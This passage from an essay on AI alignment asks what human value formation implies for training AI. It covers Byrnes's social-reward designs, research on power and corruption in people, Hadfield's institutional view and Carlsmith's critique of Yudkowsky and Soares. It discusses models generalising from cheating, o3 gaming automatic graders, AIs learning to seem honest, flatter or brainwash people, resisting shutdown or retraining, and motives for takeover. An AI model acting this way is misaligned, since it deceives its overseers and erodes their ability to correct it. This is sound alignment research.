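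Byrnes favours the explanation from text. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he attributes people's pride in following rules to an innate reward for others' approval, and says language models behave somewhat similarly because they learned to imitate people. He expects that a robot secretly rewarded for following rules, if it hadn't learned to imitate people, would only learn to want to be noticed following them. If so, telling the robot that cheating was allowed shouldn't affect its character, because it wouldn't have one in the relevant sense.

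An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying what models read about cheating during pretraining. Researchers would pretrain several small models, as Tice and colleagues did, and reward each for the same cheats, with and without permission. The explanations make different predictions about models that cheat without permission.

| Pretraining text about people who cheat | Prediction if the connection comes from text | Prediction if it comes from learning dynamics alone |
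|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Misconduct spreads | Misconduct spreads |
| Links between cheating and bad character removed | Little spread | Misconduct still spreads |
| Links reversed, so that cheats are kind in other ways | Cheating makes the model kinder elsewhere | Misconduct still spreads |

Removing the links between cheating and character from pretraining data would be difficult. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove only text about AI, and even that flagged 9% of their data. Ideas about cheating and character appear throughout fiction, law, sport and school rules, and a model that had read none of it might not understand permission either. It would be easier to control what a model associates with an invented act. Researchers could make up a harmless coding habit, write documents that associate it with cruelty for one model and with generosity for another, and then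 reward the habit in both. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so all the models could share the first nine-tenths.

Each condition would need several runs, because Jose and Stastny's runs varied so much. The result would probably be a mixture, with the learning rule determining how much credit goes to a general trait and the text determining which acts belong to that trait.

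Even a clear result in favour of text wouldn't show that models are unlike people, because children also grow up hearing that cheats can't be trusted, and an eight-year-old's idea of a "helpful person" comes largely from what other people say. If the way remarks about character affect children depends on ideas they have picked up from their culture, then models and children may have learned the same psychology from the same source.

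### Whether experiments on AI replace the human evidence

Direct experiments on models have clear advantages. Researchers can give a model a reward button, change its beliefs about its grader and repeat its training from the same starting point, none of which they could do with a child. Pope's shift towards machine-learning results reflects this. For a developer who wants to know whether a particular model will generalise from cheating, a few training runs are more useful than the 128 experiments that Deci and colleagues pooled.

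But AI experiments have so far given mixed results on whether cheating usually spreads, and researchers can use human results to decide what to vary next. In people, the effect of a reward depends on whether they expected it. Most experiments on models don't vary expectation separately from the reward itself. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same tasks and rewards, but mention the scoring in only one copy's prompts. If models resemble the children in Lepper's study, the copy told about the scoring should afterwards put less effort into unscored tasks than the other copy.

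Human lives also cover lengths of time and kinds of temptation that AI experiments don't. The AISI team tested models of up to about 120 billion parameters, and Jose and Stastny's training lasted 24 steps. Soldiers who came home from Vietnam had lived with an easily available reward for months, and researchers followed them for years afterwards. No experiment of comparable length has studied an AI that keeps learning while it has some control over its own reward, so cases like theirs remain some of the closest evidence available.

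## Using human value formation to design AI training

If human lives are good evidence about AI, developers can use them to choose what an AI experiences in training and what it gets rewarded for. Which of these matters more depends on the kind of AI, as Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. Language models imitate people, so they already act to some extent as if they care what others think of them, though researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more capable. An AI built mainly by reinforcement won't care what others think unless its programmers write this into the reward function. Under the usual theories, an AI that maximises a fixed measure of how good the world is couldn't care about approval in the way people do.

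For language models, the human evidence mostly suggests changes to the training text and to how tasks are presented, as in inoculation prompting. Developers can test these changes directly. Nobody can yet test the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, so researchers have to rely much more on the human evidence when designing its training.

### Two social rewards

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that researchers have just built a brain-like AI. It is capable, ruthless and cheap to run, and other groups will have one within a year or two. Its programmers ask Byrnes what to put in the reward function. He starts from the fact that people also have a reward function, which sometimes leads to compassion and honesty.

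Byrnes thinks a few related brain circuits produce four kinds of social reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether they see someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person's feelings are about them.

| | Someone's feelings in general | Someone's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's distress feels bad | Approval Reward: a friend's admiration feels good and a friend's blame feels bad |
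| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: an enemy's annoyance feels good, which leads to picking fights |

Sympathy Reward makes a learner want people to feel more pleasure and less distress. A very capable AI that wanted only this might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, since that could produce more pleasure than ordinary life. It might also replace people with hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Sympathy Reward wouldn't penalize either plan, because it depends on how people feel, not on what they agreed to.

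Byrnes therefore wants to add Approval Reward, which makes people want their friends to think well of them. People also get some of this reward from only imagining a friend's reaction, and Byrnes thinks this is why they feel pride and behave well in private. For example, someone saving up for a car enjoys saving long before they have the car, because they are proud of saving. An AI with Approval Reward might refuse to drug people because it took pride in respecting their wishes.

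Byrnes would leave out the two rewards that involve enemies. Programmers could do this by making the AI treat everyone as a friend, and he argues it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He also sees no use for the drives behind play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared. But he thinks people respond to others' feelings partly by briefly feeling the same thing, so leaving out a major emotion might interfere with sympathy. He concedes an AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

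Status-seeking is harder to leave out. Byrnes doesn't want it in an AI, but he thinks it comes from Approval Reward, which he thinks also makes people proud of being honest.

### Whom the AI would care about

Byrnes discusses three ways an AI with these rewards could still turn out badly. One is that it cares about the wrong things. People seem to have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but people differ about flies. An AI whose detectors were too narrow might care as little about us as we do about bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

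Better detectors would help, and engineers can already build good ones for speech. But people also change whom they care about. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them once their friends do. Sympathy can also lead people to care about fewer others, because another person's distress is unpleasant to feel, and one way to stop feeling it is to stop treating that person as someone who matters. An AI with Sympathy Reward could learn to do the same.

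Byrnes is inclined to make the AI care about people and not animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, because most people want them treated well when that requires no sacrifice. But factory farming shows that people can accept animals being treated badly when better treatment would make food more expensive.

### Good conduct without a balance of power

Another worry is that people behave well only because others might catch them. In a dialogue Byrnes wrote between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this only because it could really happen. A superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody could ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

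The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they don't try to brainwash. Byrnes also notices that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right, but he worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind much. So he seems to be protecting his idea of himself as honest more than his reputation. This is a fair point, but it comes from one person's introspection, and Byrnes describes himself as unusually scrupulous.

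*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combines 106 experimental results from 48 papers and 14,871 people, some of whom researchers had temporarily made to feel powerful. On average, this had no clear effect on how much they helped, gave or cooperated, but it seemed to matter whether others could see what they did. The effects below are in standard deviations.

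| Could others see the act? | Number of results | Effect of feeling powerful | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not stated | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

Byrnes's pessimist would predict this pattern, but the data behind it have problems. In Zhu and colleagues' list of studies, five of the 13 private results have a negative effect next to a confidence interval that fits a positive one. Four of the ten public results, including the three largest, look like two experiments counted twice, once as unpublished work and once as a published article, because the sample sizes and the share of women are identical. About 60% of all the results come from methods such as asking people to remember having power, which is very different from giving them power.

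Social class shows a similar but tiny pattern. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports that the correlation between class and helpfulness was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. Some results are more favourable to power. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power can make people more helpful. It studied only helpful acts that did nothing for the helper's status.

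Power may strengthen the tendencies people already have. W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies. The review linked power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment. If power does strengthen existing tendencies, and does so in AI too, the values an AI has before it gains power matter a great deal.

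*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) suggests that good values may also wear away. Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much money they and their followers received, including through options that increased the leader's earnings but reduced the group's total. Among 478 people, having more followers and more freedom of choice each led to more corruption. A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time and found that honest leaders behaved better at first, but that their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The second study is closer to the AI case than most of the research because it tracks the same people as they use real power, though only over modest sums of money.

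Research on power also has a poor replication record. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, in a group of 42 people, those who held expansive poses took more risks and had more testosterone. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people. The poses made them feel more powerful but had no detectable effect on risk-taking or testosterone. The review article *Interpersonal Power* adds that in many experiments, participants may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected. Field studies have a different problem, since corrupt people may be more likely to seek power in the first place.

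No experiment can give anyone unchecked power, so the only evidence about how people behave with it comes from history. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". But Lee's power was never absolute, and his government imprisoned an opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, for 23 years without trial.

Leopold II of Belgium is a more useful case because he held limited and almost unlimited power at the same time. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country extended the vote and restricted child labour. In the Congo, which he ruled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents enforced rubber quotas by taking hostages, mutilating people and killing them. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the contrast to argue that a ruler's conduct depends on the limits he faces. However, Leopold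 may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, so the limits on his power may not fully explain the difference.

Byrnes concludes that pride in good conduct can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it forms in the right way. His example is Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have become interested in wine because people he admires know about it, or he may have loved wine first and come to admire people who know about it.

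Byrnes thinks the first route is risky for an AI. Suppose developers reward it whenever someone called Hugh approves of what it did. Hugh may approve for many reasons, but he shows approval in every rewarded case, so the AI will probably learn to seek his approval. Byrnes also expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's reactions more directly.

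He prefers the second route, in which programmers would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. He hopes these drives, together with Approval Reward, would grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". This AI would study how the world could survive the arrival of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it.

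Byrnes admits that he is partly describing himself and that the mechanism is still hazy to him. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. Some scientists who presumably delight in understanding things have still fabricated results, which is an obvious counterexample.

### When the goal outweighs the pride

Byrnes's third worry is that an AI's desire for certain outcomes will gradually outweigh its pride in good conduct. An AI that wanted universal bliss but also wanted to follow social norms might slowly change the norms until people accepted bliss. It could do this without breaking any norm or even planning the change, just as human culture has changed a great deal with hardly anyone planning it.

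The optimist answers that pride doesn't have to be short-sighted. An AI that cared about its effect on the world could notice that its actions were shifting people's values, and disapprove. People also have both kinds of motive, and most of them wouldn't force a stranger into a pleasure machine. Finally, Sympathy Reward would lead to forced bliss if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the AI's other motives. Byrnes agrees that the problem can be solved in principle, though nobody knows the right strength.

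That strength may also change as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the AI scores each plan by

$$sH + aP$$

where $H$ is the happiness the plan produces, $P$ is how proud the AI would be of carrying it out, and $s$ and $a$ are the strengths of the two motives. Ordinary help has $H = 7$ and $P = 0$, while forced bliss has $H = 17$ and $P = -10$. The AI then chooses forced bliss only if $s$ is greater than $a$. If new technology raises the happiness from forced bliss to 1,007, the AI chooses it whenever $s$ is more than a hundredth of $a$. The numbers are invented, but they show how a balance that is safe for one AI could be unsafe for a more capable one, unless its shame at a terrible plan grows as fast as the plan's benefits.

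Developers would also have to decide how long to keep training the AI's reactions to things like dishonesty. If they continue forever, new technology will eventually produce cases where the training labels are wrong. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing, since people's values keep changing too.

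### A different body, culture and pace of life

Human social drives have always operated in learners who have a human body and grow up in a human culture at human speed. Byrnes warns that the same drives may lead to different behaviour in an AI. This is a version of Yudkowsky's "detached lever" problem, in which someone copies part of a system without the machinery that makes it work, though here the missing part is a human childhood rather than innate brain machinery.

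A baby has feelings, which may help it to recognise the same feelings in others. An AI might have no such feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch many videos of people until it has formed concepts of their emotions. Programmers would then find these concepts inside the AI and connect them to its reward function. Videos could support Sympathy Reward, but for Approval Reward the AI would also have to talk with real people, because the people in videos don't react to it. Developers would have one advantage over parents, since they could choose whose approval the AI cares about. But nobody has a complete account of human emotions to guide them.

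In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a much simpler kind of sympathy in simulated agents with something like bodies. They based their simplest set-up on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. The Possessor can only eat or pass food to the Partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The round ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

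The Possessor earns reward by reducing its drive, a measure of bodily need that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. In some versions, the Possessor's drive also includes half of the Partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

A well-fed Possessor that passes food instead of eating it takes a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its drive by about 0.3 on average. Without the shared drive, it gets nothing in return, so it should always eat. With the shared drive, feeding a hungry Partner reduces the Possessor's own drive by about 1.5, so passing is worth the risk.

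The agents learned to behave as this arithmetic suggests. Possessors that could see the Partner's energy but didn't share its drive hardly ever helped. Those that shared the drive without seeing the energy often passed food, whether or not the Partner needed it. Those that did both passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

In a harder version, the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it to the Partner. It could observe the Partner's energy only through an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the energy. Some Possessors learned to read expressions by practising on their own.

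| The Possessor's link to the Partner | Survival time if it learned to read expressions | Survival time if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 342–356 steps | 295–368 steps |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 steps | 1,125–1,182 steps |

This illustrates Byrnes's claim that knowing what others need doesn't make a learner care about them. But it is weak evidence for it, because the researchers had given the Possessor no reason to help other than the shared drive. The result about expressions is more informative. The Possessor could understand the Partner by studying itself only because both produced expressions in exactly the same way, and an AI without a human body couldn't learn about people this way.

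Designing an AI's sympathy to work as it does in this model might also make it less dangerous. These agents try to keep energy at a healthy level, so once the Partner is well fed, more food brings no benefit. An AI with this kind of sympathy would have no reason to pursue endless bliss. It might still keep people at the healthy level against their will, or change their expressions instead of helping them. Yoshida and Man gave their agents neither option.

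### Institutions instead of instincts

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, draws a different lesson from human life in *Alignment is social* (2025). She argues that people behave acceptably because groups decide together what is acceptable and punish what isn't. Courts do this formally, and colleagues do it informally when they discuss whether it was all right to leave the milk out. In hunter-gatherer camps, the rule is that everyone present when there is food gets to eat, even those who didn't help gather it.

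A person can join any human community and work out its rules by watching. Hadfield calls this normative competence and wants AI to have it, because no list of rules can cover every situation. An AI told not to draw only white men may apply the rule to German soldiers of 1943, while a graphic designer would ask what the client wanted. Hadfield has the same objection to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. A phrase like "due process" can guide a society only because courts settle arguments about what it means.

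Hadfield and colleagues are testing whether language-model agents that join an established group learn its rules better when they are prompted to pay attention to what the group punishes. Some of the rules are deliberately silly, so an agent can't guess them from general principles. The abstract of the talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also proposes that developers use reinforcement to train models to justify their behaviour in debate, and that juries of ordinary people help oversee models.

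Normative competence would probably make AI more useful, but an AI could have it without caring about norms, just as a sociopath can predict what a group will punish. Institutions restrain people partly through punishment, so they may fail in the situation that worries Byrnes, when an AI is too powerful to punish. A model that learns to win debates may also learn to be convincing instead of truthful. But institutions can also limit power and keep actions visible, which may matter a lot while people can still check what AI does.

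Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, agree that AI lacks the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. But the paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on the people who supervise AI. Their judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, and their attention is limited. They also struggle to imagine what would have happened otherwise and to check work beyond their expertise. Byrnes's plan has the same weakness, because if someone says "great!" to a wrong answer without realising it is wrong, the AI may come to take pride in giving such answers.

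Supervision also raises the question of who the supervisors represent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares AI to an agent acting for a principal, as an employee acts for an employer. The agent and principal may have different objectives or different information, and there may be several principals who want different things. An AI that learned to want the approval of a few people could therefore be well aligned with them but badly aligned with everyone else.

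### Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

Byrnes's plan assumes that a safe AI should be at least somewhat like humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this assumption in a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. The essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training will give AI strange motives, that the world such an AI wants most would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence would get what it wants.

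Carlsmith agrees this is a serious problem for what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, which shapes the whole future according to its own values and accepts no correction. But he thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. For such an AI, what it wants most in the long run matters less than which actions it refuses to take now. Similarly, an honest person refuses to lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later.

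Carlsmith thinks an AI may still refuse in cases like this even if its concepts differ somewhat from ours. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI will sometimes act differently, but it may still refuse to lie in the cases that matter. Similarly, two people can disagree about odd hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy. An image classifier can also recognise most new pictures of cats even if its concept of a cat doesn't quite match ours. Asking it for the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because that pushes its concept to an extreme.

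The book also argues that an AI with many strange motives will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that such a motive gives the AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a strong enough one. The AI may be fairly satisfied with its safe options, dislike the steps a takeover requires, or fear failing. These considerations can outweigh the motive if takeover is difficult, but they matter much less if it is easy.

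Carlsmith admits that strange motives make an AI harder to predict. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested are an example. Few people have anything like a wish to score well with an automatic grader. In most tasks that wish would look like ordinary helpfulness, so it can stay hidden until the grader rewards something that another authority doesn't want.

Giving an AI human motives has its own risks. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and an AI with the same attitudes might resist shutdown and retraining. The evidence on how people use power also counts against giving human values to a superintelligence. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines the more basic doubt that the evolutionary origins of our values may be a reason not to trust them. If so, an AI that copied our values could also copy our mistakes.

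One human trait could make an AI easier to correct. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes notes that most people think it normal for their values to change over the years, and he attributes this to Approval Reward. An AI that wanted only to cure cancer would try to keep that goal, because changing it would make a cure less likely. An AI that wanted people to approve of its motives might let them change its goals.

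A reader of Byrnes's proposal suggested making AI risk-averse instead of choosing between human and alien motives. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever its other motives. Byrnes answered that it would also prefer flattering its developers to giving honest advice they might reject, which could be fatal if the advice was about stopping someone else's dangerous AI.

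Byrnes rejects instruction-following as a goal for similar reasons. He thinks an AI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. He also expects brain-like AI to become overwhelmingly powerful soon after it first works, leaving little time to benefit from a merely obedient version. Carlsmith hopes for a longer period in which AI is capable enough to do valuable safety research but can't easily take over. During such a period, people could tolerate an AI's strange motives because they could still correct them, and any human pride or resentment it had might only get in the way. If the period is very short, the AI's own values matter much more, and both human vices and alien motives become far more dangerous.

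Carlsmith points out that developers can study part of this now by training an AI on one set of choices and checking which options it refuses in another. But those tests can't safely give the AI a real opportunity to take over, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares matters most in that situation.
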